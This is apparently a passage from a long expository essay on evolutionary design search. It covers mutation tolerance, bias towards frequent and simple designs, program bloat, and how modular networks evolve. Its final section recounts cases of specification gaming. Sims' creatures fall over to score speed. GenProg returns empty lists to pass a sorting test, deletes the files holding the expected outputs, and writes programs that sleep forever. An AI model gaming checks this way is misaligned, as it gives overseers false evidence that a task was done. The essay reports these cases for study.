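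If the first flip does no harm, circuits that carry it can survive and multiply, and the second flip can come later. The duplication of the left-wheel module in the arena-clearing robot was a harmless first step. A gradual route is therefore one on which each step maintains or raises the score. A slightly worse design can still survive for a while in programs such as Nolfi's, which keep several parents in each generation.

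Scoring determines whether such a route exists, which is why Thompson's search failed until he replaced his threshold score with a graded one.

This may also be why evolved robots rarely have the traditional chain of sensing, mapping, planning and motor control, which is useless until it is complete. A mutation that creates half a map does not improve the robot's score without a planner to use it, but a direct link from a sensor to a wheel can improve the score immediately, and further links can improve it again.

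### Designs that survive mutation

Selection also favours designs that tolerate mutation, which may be why Thompson's circuit relied on so few cells. In his setup, each cell took 18 bits of the genotype, so a circuit with 32 working cells depended on 576 bits. The probability that a copy left all of them unchanged was 0.9985^576, or about 42 per cent. For a circuit with 64 working cells, it was about 18 per cent.

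Thompson's program gave the best circuit twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. If the best circuit used 64 cells and the middle-ranked one used 32, the smaller circuit would leave slightly more intact copies. This calculation ignores crossover and the exact copy of the best circuit that the program always kept. It also overstates the advantage of using fewer cells, because it assumes that every change to a working cell does damage.

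A design's tolerance of mutations affects whether it lasts once search has found it, but search may never find a tolerant design if few genotypes produce it. Tolerance and the number of genotypes usually go together, though, because when many genotypes produce a design, their neighbours tend to produce it too.

### The arrival of the frequent

In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) worked out how long a population takes to produce a new design. They studied RNA, a molecule whose sequence of four kinds of chemical letter determines how it folds. The sequence is the genotype and the folded shape is the phenotype. There are far more sequences than shapes, and most sequences fold into one of a few shapes.

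In a diverse population, the median number of generations before a shape first appears is approximately

T = ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ).

Here N is the number of individuals, L is the number of letters in each sequence, μ is the probability that a letter mutates in one generation, and φ is the probability that a mutation in a sequence for the present shape produces the new shape. The product N × L × μ is the average number of mutations per generation. In a population where nearly everyone has the same sequence, the formula changes, but T remains inversely proportional to φ.

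*The Arrival of the Frequent* takes its title from an experiment that began with 1,000 simulated molecules, all with the same shape. Two other shapes were fitter, one common and one rare. A mutation produced the common shape with a probability of 0.067 and the rare shape with a probability of 0.0015. If the population had one mutation per generation, the formula would give a median wait of about 10 generations for the common shape and 460 for the rare one.

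Schaper and Louis gave the common shape a reproductive advantage of 0.2 per cent over the original and varied the advantage of the rare one. They stopped each simulation when either shape had taken over the population. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Often the population had settled on the common shape before the rare one appeared, and no single mutation could turn one into the other.

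At high mutation rates the rare shape appeared more often, but more of its mutated copies lost the shape, so it needed a larger fitness advantage to take over. This lower tolerance of mutations was a separate disadvantage from the delay in its arrival.

The difference in frequency was modest in this example. Sequences of 20 letters can form 11,219 shapes. Starting from one of the most common, the simulated population found the most accessible alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, it had still missed over 42 per cent of the shapes one mutation away from at least one sequence that forms the starting shape.

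These simulations also included effects that the toy calculation left out. A shape's overall frequency was only a rough guide to when it appeared, because some common shapes had no sequences next to those of the starting shape. Its frequency among the neighbours of those starting sequences, φ, was a much better guide. New shapes still appeared more slowly than the theory predicted, because similar sequences have similar neighbours, so one harmless mutation makes few new shapes available. This delay had less effect on when shapes appeared than the enormous differences in their frequency.

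Selection in engineering searches is usually much stronger than a 0.2 per cent advantage produces. Strong selection helps B spread once it has appeared, but does not make it appear sooner. It also makes A spread faster, so the population may lose the genotypes from which B was easiest to reach.

### Are the frequent designs simple?

Knowing that frequent designs appear early is most useful if somebody can tell in advance which designs are frequent. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a limit that requires little knowledge of the system:

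P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

- P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input, such as a genotype, produces the output x.
- K(x) is the approximate complexity of x, meaning the length of its shortest description in bits. No general method can compute the exact length, so the researchers estimate it by how far a compression program can shorten x.
- a is a positive constant, roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the complexity of the most complex one.
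- b is a second constant, which is 0 unless sampling suggests a better value.

Both constants depend on the rule that turns inputs into outputs (in an evolutionary search, the encoding), but not on x. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. At 20 bits, the maximum is about 1 in 1,050,000. Ten extra bits of complexity are therefore enough to produce the difference between A and B in the toy case.

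If the rule that generates the outputs is short, every probable output also has a short description. Anyone who knows the rule can list every output with its probability and assign shorter codes to the more probable ones. For example, an output with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets a code of about 11 bits. The rule and the code together fully describe the output.

The argument holds only if the rule is simple and non-linear, there are many possible outputs, and there are many more inputs than outputs. The outputs also must not be like the digits of π, which have a short description but look random to a compression program. Dingle, Camargo and Louis tested their limit on RNA folding, a model of the daily biological clock, a financial trading model and L-systems, which are sets of rules for drawing branching plants. In all four, an output's probability fell steeply as its complexity rose. In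 the L-systems, half of the inputs produced only 3 per cent of the outputs.

They also tried a rule that multiplied each input by a 32-by-32 table of random numbers. Some outputs were again far more frequent than others, but the frequent ones were not especially simple. A random table takes many bits to describe, so this rule does not meet the condition of being simple. An encoding can therefore strongly favour some designs without favouring simple ones.

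The formula gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs make up a limited share of what random sampling produces. Complex outputs may still be more common in total than simple ones, because there are many more of them.

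Johnston, Dingle and colleagues applied the idea to biology in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022). *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* summarises evidence of a strong bias towards simplicity in RNA shapes, in a model of how proteins assemble into complexes, and in a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. The bias can explain why natural protein complexes are so often symmetrical.

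Natural RNA offers a test outside the simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that randomly sampling sequences predicts very well how often different shapes occur in nature, even though the sampling ignores natural selection. Selection may still have chosen among the shapes that random sampling often produces, but it seems to have brought few of the rare ones into use.

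A random genotype is a poor model of what happens later in a search, when new designs come from mutations of old ones. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, therefore tested a related limit on the probability that a mutation turns output x into output y:

P(x → y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b)

K(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y once x is known. It is small if y is simple or resembles x. A complex y can therefore be likely if x already contains most of it.

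Researchers tested this limit on five biological models: the daily clock, a gene network, the growth of ringed seals' teeth, tiles that assemble into shapes, and simplified protein folding. The expected bias appeared in all of them except perhaps the protein model. But the limit rarely passed all three tests, which required increasingly precise predictions. The study did not simulate evolving populations, so it concerns the variation that mutation produces, not how selection acts on it.

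*A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* studies systems in which one genotype can produce several phenotypes. It again finds that some phenotypes are much more frequent than others in RNA, self-assembling tiles and simplified proteins. This supports the argument about frequency, but does not by itself show that the frequent phenotypes are simple. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have not yet determined which systems have a simplicity bias.

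For evolved controllers and circuits, what simplicity bias favours depends on what counts as the output. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet the conditions for this bias, with a network's weights as the input and the function it computes as the output. The bias is therefore towards simple behaviour, even when every network has the same wiring.

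Each genotype for Thompson's chip specified a different configuration of the cells, so no configuration was more common than another among the genotypes. But many configurations did the same thing, such as holding the output at 5 volts. A simplicity bias could therefore have affected which behaviours appeared early, but it could not have determined how the cells were connected.

### Simple designs can be modular

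Simple designs can have many separate parts, so a search that finds simple designs can still produce modules. Suppose a network has 16 units, each of which may or may not send a link to each of the other 15. Recording which of the 240 possible links exist takes 240 bits, one for each. If the wiring has a pattern, adding a brief rule that states the pattern can make the list much shorter.

| Wiring | Bits needed for the list | Separate modules? |
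|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 240 | Usually none |
| Four isolated groups of four, each wired differently | 48 | Yes |
| Four copies of one isolated group of four | 12 | Yes |
| Every unit linked to every other | 0 | None |

Both modular networks are much simpler than the network without a pattern, although the simplest of these networks has no modules. Describing four copies of one module takes only 12 bits because the module needs to be described only once. An upper limit on frequency based on complexity therefore allows repeated modules to be frequent. The symmetrical protein complexes, which consist of repeated parts, are an example.

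The version of the limit that applies to mutations leads to the same conclusion. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues point out that the string abbabbabb takes very little extra information to describe once you have abb. Similarly, a design with three copies of a module is a small step from a design with one if the encoding can copy modules. Calabretta's robots, for example, had a gene that duplicated a motor module. If the genotype lists every link separately, evolution has to build each copy from scratch, so the design's short description doesn't make it easier to reach.

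Repetition provides less support for the modules that engineers usually want, because those modules do different jobs. A designer might plan one part of a robot's controller for avoiding walls and another for gripping cylinders. Their wiring is still simpler than wiring without a pattern, as the 48-bit case shows, but copying makes it no simpler. Separate wiring also doesn't guarantee separate jobs. Simplicity bias alone therefore doesn't predict whether functional modules will evolve. That depends more on the encoding and on pressures that favour modules directly.

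### Why evolved programs fill with useless code

*Genetic programming*, the branch of evolutionary search that evolves computer programs, seems to be a counterexample to any general preference for simplicity. The programs often keep growing after their scores stop improving, and much of the added code does nothing. This growth is called *bloat*.

Suppose the best program computes x + y. The program x + y + 0 × (...) gives the same answer whatever numerical formula is in the brackets. There is one short version and an enormous number of long ones, so random changes that don't change the answer will more often lead to a long version. If the score ignores length, selection does not reverse this.

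Useless code can also protect the useful part. Suppose a program has ten instructions, all necessary, and each copy gets one random change. Every change hits a necessary instruction. If the program also has 90 useless instructions, only one change in ten does. The longer program leaves far more working copies, although it is no better at its task. The extra code gives no such protection if each instruction has its own fixed chance of changing, because a longer program then gets more changes per copy on average.

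Tolerance of mutation can thus make a design smaller or larger. Thompson's genotypes had a fixed length, so a circuit could become more tolerant only by relying on fewer of its cells. A genotype that can grow may also become more tolerant by adding code that does nothing around its working part.

Bloat is consistent with the limit on P(x), because K(x) measures the complexity of the output, which here is what the program computes. The long versions of x + y all have the same simple behaviour, and each one helps make that behaviour frequent by adding another genotype that produces it. The same search can therefore favour both simple behaviour and long, untidy programs.

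A designer who wants short programs has to limit or penalise length. A maximum length stops the growth but still allows useless code below the limit. Subtracting points for length removes more of that code, but may also remove spare parts that a later mutation could have used. The copied left-wheel module in Calabretta's robot was useless when it first appeared, and a strong enough penalty on size would have eliminated it before the two copies could specialise.

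## When does evolution produce modules?

A penalty on size can remove useful spare parts, but a penalty on links can lead evolution to build modules. Without some such pressure, simulated evolution seldom produces designs that divide into subsystems. This is because non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score slightly higher, according to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009). Even a search that starts from a modular design soon loses it, because so many possible mutations would join one module to another that at least one nearly always raises the score.

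Organisms nevertheless have organs, limbs and separate signalling pathways, so biologists have looked for what the simulations leave out. Candidates include goals that change over time, a fitness penalty for each link, and mutations that tend to weaken links. Comparing them requires a way to measure how modular a network is.

### Measuring modular wiring

The usual measure is a score called Q. Suppose a network has L links, and someone sorts its nodes into groups. The *degree* of a node is the number of links that end at it. For each group, l is the number of links with both ends inside the group, and d is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Then

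Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²],

with one term in the sum for each group. The fraction l/L is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The squared term is roughly the share that would lie there if the links were random but every node kept its degree. A program tries many ways of grouping the nodes and reports the highest Q it finds.

Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links. Each triangle contains three of them, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. If each triangle is a group, Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0.

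Q depends only on where the links are, so it does not measure what any group does. It also tends to be higher in networks with few links. A chain of eight nodes has no clusters, but dividing it into groups of three, two and three gives a Q of about 0.38, slightly more than the two triangles. So a high Q alone is weak evidence that a network has separate parts with separate jobs.

### Goals that change but share their parts

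In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits made entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. A second goal replaced the AND with OR. For example, if x = 1, y = 0, w = 1 and z = 1, the two XORs give 1 and 0, so the correct output is 0 for the first goal and 1 for the second.

When the goal stayed the same, the search typically produced compact circuits without modules, including one with ten gates. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between *modularly varying goals*, which combine the same subgoals in different ways. These runs typically produced modular circuits. One had eleven gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one to combine their outputs. After each switch, mutations that rewired the circuit for the new goal spread quickly through the population.

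An engineer might well draw the same three modules. An XOR takes four NAND gates and an OR takes three, so a textbook circuit for the second goal also has eleven gates. Counting its four inputs as nodes, it has 20 links. Each XOR module contains eight of them and has a total degree of 17, while the OR module contains two and has a total degree of 6. This gives

Q = 2 × [8/20 − (17/40)²] + [2/20 − (6/40)²],

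or about 0.52. Kashtan and colleagues use a rescaled version of Q, so their scores are not directly comparable with this figure. On their scale, non-modular systems score around 0, modular ones usually score above 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

Changing the goal also let the search find a perfect circuit in fewer generations, and the speed-up was greater for harder goals. It grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times as large, so with varying goals it takes only about twice as long. Switching between goals that did not share subgoals usually disrupted the search and produced no modules.

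Kashtan and colleagues explain both effects with a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a system has two inputs and two outputs, and the first output is a times the first input plus b times the second. The first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, so a + b = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this, including a = b = ½. The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, so a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both goals, so the first output depends only on the first input. By the same reasoning, the second output depends only on the second input, which makes the two parts of the system separate.

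The search never faces both goals at once, but each one pulls it towards its own set of solutions, and the alternation brings it to the point they share. If the goals switch very quickly, selection in effect acts on the average of the two squared errors:

½[(a + b − 1)² + (a − b − 1)²] = (a − 1)² + b².

Any move away from the modular solution raises this average. Under the first goal alone, every point on the line a + b = 1 has zero error. These points differ only by a small penalty on link strength, so the search moves along the line very slowly. The second goal removes this slow stage.

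In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) object that nobody knows how many natural environments vary in this way, or whether they change often enough to matter. They do mention one piece of supporting evidence, that bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks.

An engineer can choose the goals, so the rarity of such environments matters less. But to write a series of goals that share subgoals, the engineer first has to identify the subgoals. Kashtan and Alon's goals already contained the division into two XORs and a final combination, although the search had to find the arrangement of gates. Their experiment therefore shows that a search can turn a division of the problem into a division of the circuit, but it is weaker evidence that the search would discover a useful division by itself.

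### A cost for every link

Clune and colleagues tested another possibility, that modules are a by-product of saving on wiring. Nerve connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Neuroscientists had suggested that selection for fewer and shorter connections might make brains modular, but nobody had tested the idea with evolving networks. In an evolutionary search, a *connection cost* is a penalty on the number or length of a network's links.

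The main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object, and the two sides had slightly different sets of patterns. A network had to report whether both sides contained an object. Its performance was the percentage of the 256 possible images it classified correctly. The task never changed during a run.

In 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a smaller total of squared link lengths. Performance mattered more, so the program considered this total in only a quarter of its comparisons. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

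| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, the researchers took 50 perfect networks from each condition and switched the question from "Is there an object on both sides?" to "Is there an object on either side?", or the reverse. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted many times faster. Perfect networks were also easier to find with the cost. Collecting 50 for the "both sides" task took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it.

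Clune and colleagues suggest two reasons why the extra requirement improved performance: networks with fewer links have fewer values for evolution to adjust, and a mutation in a modular network disturbs only one part of it. They also used another search to find the best network for each combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at all levels of modularity, so selection for performance alone did little to favour the modular ones. Below a certain connection cost, however, perfect networks tended to be more modular as the cost fell.

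Several checks support the idea that the connection cost produced the modules. Replacing it with a random score did not have the same effect, but penalizing the number of links instead of their length did. The connection cost still produced modules when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, with a median Q of 0.35. Another research group also found that a connection cost produced modules when it evolved layouts for computer chips.

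In the retina experiments, a connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective, and combining the two produced more than either alone. The cost had the greater advantage when the goal changed too slowly for variation to have much effect.

Whether a penalty on links favours modules depends on its form. In the model with two inputs and the single goal a + b = 1, Kashtan and colleagues penalised the square of each link's strength. Two links of strength ½ then have a total penalty of ½² + ½² = ½, while one link of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, so the non-modular solution is favoured. A penalty on the number of links instead favours the modular solution, which uses one link rather than two.

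Even a penalty on each link may not produce the designer's modules. In the same model, setting a = 0 and b = 1 also satisfies the first goal with one link, but from the other input. The penalty removes unnecessary links, but which links are necessary depends on the task.

### Swimming robots and jointed bodies

*Modularity and Sparsity* (Livingston et al., 2016) looked for the link between sparse wiring and modules in a physical robot called Tadro. The robot floated in a round tank, swam by flapping its tail and had two light sensors. Its controller had six units between the sensors and two outputs, one for the tail's angle and one for its flapping speed. The genotype specified which of the 60 possible connections existed and whether each was positive or negative.

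Livingston and colleagues evolved ten robot controllers for ten generations. Each controller had two five-minute trials in a tank, and its score was the amount of light the robot collected. They expected the controllers' networks to lose unnecessary links and develop separate modules for steering and propulsion. The average score doubled, but neither modularity (Q) nor the proportion of missing links rose overall.

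They still regard the result as support for Clune's explanation. Across the 100 controllers, networks with fewer links tended to have a higher Q. Within generations, the score was more closely related to having few links to the outputs than to Q. This suggests that selection can act on the number of links, with modularity changing as a side effect.

However, the score did not include a connection cost. Clune and colleagues found little modularity when they selected for performance alone, so the lack of a trend in the tank is consistent with their results. The experiment did not test whether a connection cost would produce modules in a physical robot. With only one population and ten generations, it could also have missed a slow change.

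Because of a programming fault, signals circulating among the middle units soon exceeded the largest number the robot's processor could store, which made the outputs oscillate wildly. The most successful line of controllers had no links to the output for flapping speed, so the tail always flapped at its fastest rate. Removing those links also kept the oscillations out of that output, so the advantage of having fewer links there may have come partly from the fault.

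A robot's body can also affect whether modules evolve. *Morphological Modularity Can Enable the Evolution of Robot Behavior to Scale Linearly* (2016) cites 2011 work by Bongard showing that modular controllers evolve in robots with certain body plans. In later experiments, such bodies evolved too.

The 2016 study examined what modules were good for. It used a simulated robot with two arms, each with a distance sensor. The arms had to point at some spheres and away from others. In the modular version, each arm moved independently and its sensor affected only its own motor. In a non-modular version, the arms were rigidly joined and turned together.

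Four possible spheres on each side made 16 combinations. The modular robots needed testing in only four to become equally reliable in all 16, because they treated a new combination as two familiar objects. A modular controller was not enough if moving one arm changed what the other arm's sensor detected. The researchers built the modules into these robots, so this part of the work shows an advantage of modules rather than how they evolve.

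### How mutations change a link

Whether modules evolve can also depend on how a program makes mutations. Most simulations change a link by adding a random number to its strength. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared this with multiplying the strength by a random number. They argue that multiplication is closer to biology, where several mutations together change how strongly a protein binds by roughly the product of their separate effects.

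A weak link tends to stay weak when mutations multiply its strength instead of adding to it. If a link has a strength of 0.01, adding 0.05 makes it six times as strong, but multiplying it by 1.5 raises it only to 0.015. In the main version of the multiplicative rule, links also tend to shrink, because multiplying by 0.5 is as likely as multiplying by 1.5, and doing both leaves a link with three quarters of its original strength.

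The researchers first tried the two rules on a pair of numbers that had to add up to 1, the same condition as the first goal in Kashtan's model. Addition left the solutions spread along the whole line a + b = 1, while multiplication gathered them near its two ends, where one of the numbers was close to zero.

They then evolved networks with two layers of links. The task was modular, since each group of inputs had to affect its own group of outputs. Both kinds of mutation produced networks that performed well, but only multiplication produced modular ones. This happened with a fixed goal and no penalty for connections. Adding random numbers could also remove unnecessary links, but only if no link could have a negative strength.

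Making mutations remove links more often does not always produce modules. Clune and colleagues made mutations ten times as likely to remove a link as to add one, but their networks neither had fewer links nor became modular. The link strengths were whole numbers, so a link could not weaken gradually to almost zero. This may explain why their results differed from Friedlander's, although the two studies also used different tasks and kinds of network.

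Other experiments have combined these influences. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) evolved simple models of gene regulation networks, changing the fitness function over time and using mutations that favoured nodes with few incoming links. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2015) kept a connection cost, changed the starting population, and found that modules evolved faster when the first networks had few links.

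Programmers can unexpectedly influence whether modules evolve through their choice of mutation rules, even when that choice seems neutral. Mutating by adding a random number, for example, may be one reason why computer searches produce fewer modules than biological evolution. The available mutations also affected how the arena-clearing robot's controller divided its work, because one of them duplicated modules.

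### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Most of these experiments measure structural modules, which depend only on the wiring, but a designer usually wants functional ones. The retina experiment shows that a network can have the first kind without the second. In the runs with a connection cost, 56 per cent of the final networks had the left and right inputs in different structural modules. Only 39 per cent had one unit that gave a perfect answer for the left side and another that did so for the right. So at least 17 per cent separated the inputs but lacked at least one of these units.

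Clune and colleagues also tried a task they considered impossible to divide because it required information from the entire retina. A connection cost still raised Q, although less than on the original task. Networks evolved with this cost therefore formed some clusters even when the task had no separate subproblems.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found the opposite difference. Their networks had to solve a logic problem in three stages. The first stage applied AND to four pairs of inputs, the second applied XOR to pairs of those results, and the third applied AND to the final two. For example, the inputs 00, 11, 01 and 11 give 0, 1, 0 and 1 after the first stage, 1 and 1 after the second, and 1 after the third.

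The score depended only on the final answer, so networks did not have to follow these stages. The researchers counted how many of the intermediate results each network computed anyway. They considered a subproblem solved if one of the network's units separated all the inputs for which the result was true from all those for which it was false.

Networks evolved with a connection cost solved significantly more of the subproblems than networks evolved for performance alone. Their modules also tended to form a hierarchy, with smaller modules inside larger ones. The networks evolved for performance alone tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. Across the networks, the share of subproblems solved correlated with both modularity (0.87) and hierarchy (0.96).

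To separate these influences, Mengistu and colleagues evolved another group of networks with a connection cost while also selecting for low modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more subproblems, and adapted faster to a new problem. A network can therefore compute the steps an engineer would expect without having clearly separate clusters of links.

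The test for subproblems leaves some doubt, because a unit may contain the answer to a subproblem without the rest of the network using it, and the unit may also have other roles. To show that the unit plays the role it would have in the designer's solution, a researcher would have to change its output and check whether the network's final answer changes as it would in that solution.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

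*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the insides of networks that did exactly the same task but were produced by different kinds of search. Each network took a pixel's position and gave its colour, so running it for every position produced a picture. The researchers could also draw each internal unit's output as a picture and so see how the network built up the final image.

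One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents for the next generation. The program mutated the parents' networks, which started small and gradually gained units and links. Users had no common target and could change direction whenever they saw something interesting. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull.

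Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network produced a skull that looked identical to the original.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the same calculations helped draw both sides. Different internal units corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

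In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made one eye wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the skull without producing a recognisable variation. The researchers call the Picbreeder network's organisation "unified", because one mechanism handles each regularity, such as symmetry, and "factored", because independent features can change separately.

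The comparison rests on only three images, the skull and two others analysed in an appendix. The researchers judged the networks' organisation largely by looking at the internal pictures and at the effects of changing weights. They hand-picked the examples in their main illustrations but published the full set. Huizinga and colleagues had earlier found that similarly orderly networks were common on Picbreeder, so the evidence about Picbreeder is broader than the evidence for the comparison with training.

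Evolution may not generally produce tidier networks than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce pictures from the site as fixed targets. The resulting networks had far more units and links than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a fixed target was an important cause of the original networks' tidiness, though human choices and gradual growth may also have contributed.

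The order of discovery may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and later a skull. Each step could reuse the earlier ones. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished skull, so it didn't have to find a shared rule for the two sides before drawing them. People may also have chosen symmetrical pictures because they found them attractive. If so, they favoured networks with an orderly internal structure without seeing the networks themselves.

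In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether such an organisation has practical advantages. One task was to reproduce y = |x|, whose slopes on either side of zero differ only in sign. They built networks by hand in which a single weight could change both slopes, and compared them with networks trained from random weights.

They then retrained both kinds of network using only positive values of x, repeatedly changing the target slope and returning it to its original value. With a shared weight, the negative side can change and return together with the positive side, but without one, each round of training can damage the negative side because it is missing from the data. The hand-built networks lost substantially less of the original function. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage on an image version of the test.

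This supports the idea that the internal differences matter, although the work is not fully independent, since Lehman and Stanley also took part in the earlier study. The advantage was limited, because even a suitable change could break the shared structure if the new slope was too far from the old one. The images came from networks already known for their orderly organisation, so the result does not show how often evolution produces networks with this advantage.

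### Would a designer have drawn the same modules?

Evolved modules match the parts of a task best when those parts are clearly independent. Clune and colleagues gave networks five separate XOR problems, each with its own inputs and output. Evolution produced a separate module for each problem in nearly every run with a connection cost, but almost never without one. The retina task has two separate subproblems but combines their answers into a single output, and the expected division of the inputs appeared in just over half of the runs.

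The arena-clearing robot's jobs were much harder to separate because they shared so many movements. A connection cost might have favoured sharing links between jobs, since one set of links can have a lower cost than two. There is no obvious reason why it would have divided the controller according to the names of the jobs.

An evolutionary search may produce something else even where the intended modules would work well. Livingston and colleagues built a controller for Tadro by hand, in which one sensor controlled the tail's angle and the other controlled how fast it flapped. The controller had two separate chains of two links each, so Q = 2 × [2/4 − (4/8)²] = 0.5. This hand-built controller collected nearly twice as much light as the best evolved controller in its best trial. The encoding could represent the hand-built design, but ten generations of selection had not found it.

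Evolved modules are likely to match a designer's plan when the plan follows divisions in the task itself and the search favours keeping those parts separate. Varying the goals while reusing the same subgoals can favour this separation, and so can penalising connections, which removes links the task does not need. If the plan instead follows names that an observer gives to behaviour, the search may still produce modules, but there is little reason to expect them to match the plan.

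## When does an unplanned design fail at the intended job?

An engineer can't tell from a design's structure alone whether it does its job. Thompson's circuit distinguished its two tones even though it had no modules and no clock, while Layzell's radio scored well as an oscillator although it did not oscillate. Failures like the radio have three main causes. The score may leave out something the designer wanted, the simulator may model the physics incorrectly, or the tests may cover too few of the conditions in which the design has to work.

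### What the evidence consists of

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes that include many of the best-known failures. The organisers asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers behind the chosen stories became co-authors, including Karl Sims, Robert Feldt and Kai Olav Ellefsen, whose experiments appear below.

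First-hand accounts like these are good evidence that something happened, but the paper's second-hand accounts are less reliable. For example, Thompson was not a co-author, and the paper exaggerates how sensitive his circuit was to temperature.

The collection can't show how often searches fail. The 90 submissions might have come from 1,000 searches or 1,000,000, because nobody counted the ones that went as planned. The organisers were also choosing highlights, and researchers could only submit failures they had noticed. Published experiments underrepresent failures, because researchers usually report the final version and leave out earlier ones that went wrong. Lehman and colleagues think that scores which miss the designer's intention are probably the most common source of surprise, but this is an impression. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are.

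### Scores that leave something out

In 1994 Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. The search varied each creature's body together with the small neural network that controlled its joints. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements that would push the creatures along the ground. The search scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some turned somersaults to travel farther.

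A stiff pole shows why falling scored well. If a pole 10 metres tall topples without slipping, its midpoint moves 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres a second over ten seconds. A pole 20 metres tall averages 1 metre a second. No joint has to move, and every mutation that makes the body taller raises the score. Walking is harder to evolve because several joints have to move in the right order before the creature gets anywhere. Sims removed the reward for falling by giving each creature time to fall before the scoring began.

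Changing a score can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump, first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that stood still. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, which a tower could not increase by standing still. Some creatures, made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, now scored nearly ten times as high as before. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. A 70 cm pole that turns upside down raises its foot by about 70 cm, ten times as high as a 7 cm jump.

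Krcah's scores would have worked for short, squat bodies, but the search could also produce bodies he had not pictured, and the scores failed for those.

Tests for software have similar gaps. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

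No human programmer would submit that repair, which is probably why nobody had written a test to catch it. One extra test, checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input, would be enough.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare, the test gave perfect scores to all the candidates. In a third project, the score limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In all these cases, changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working repairs.

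A score can also measure the right result without requiring the ability behind it. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Each simulated agent had to learn during its life which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers presented the objects several times and rewarded or punished the agent for eating them. They also randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

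The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. This worked because food and poison always alternated. A network could reverse its most recent outcome each time, eating and refraining in turn, and always be right without seeing the object. The researchers then randomised the order. If food and poison are equally likely at each step, alternating is right only half the time on average, no better than guessing.

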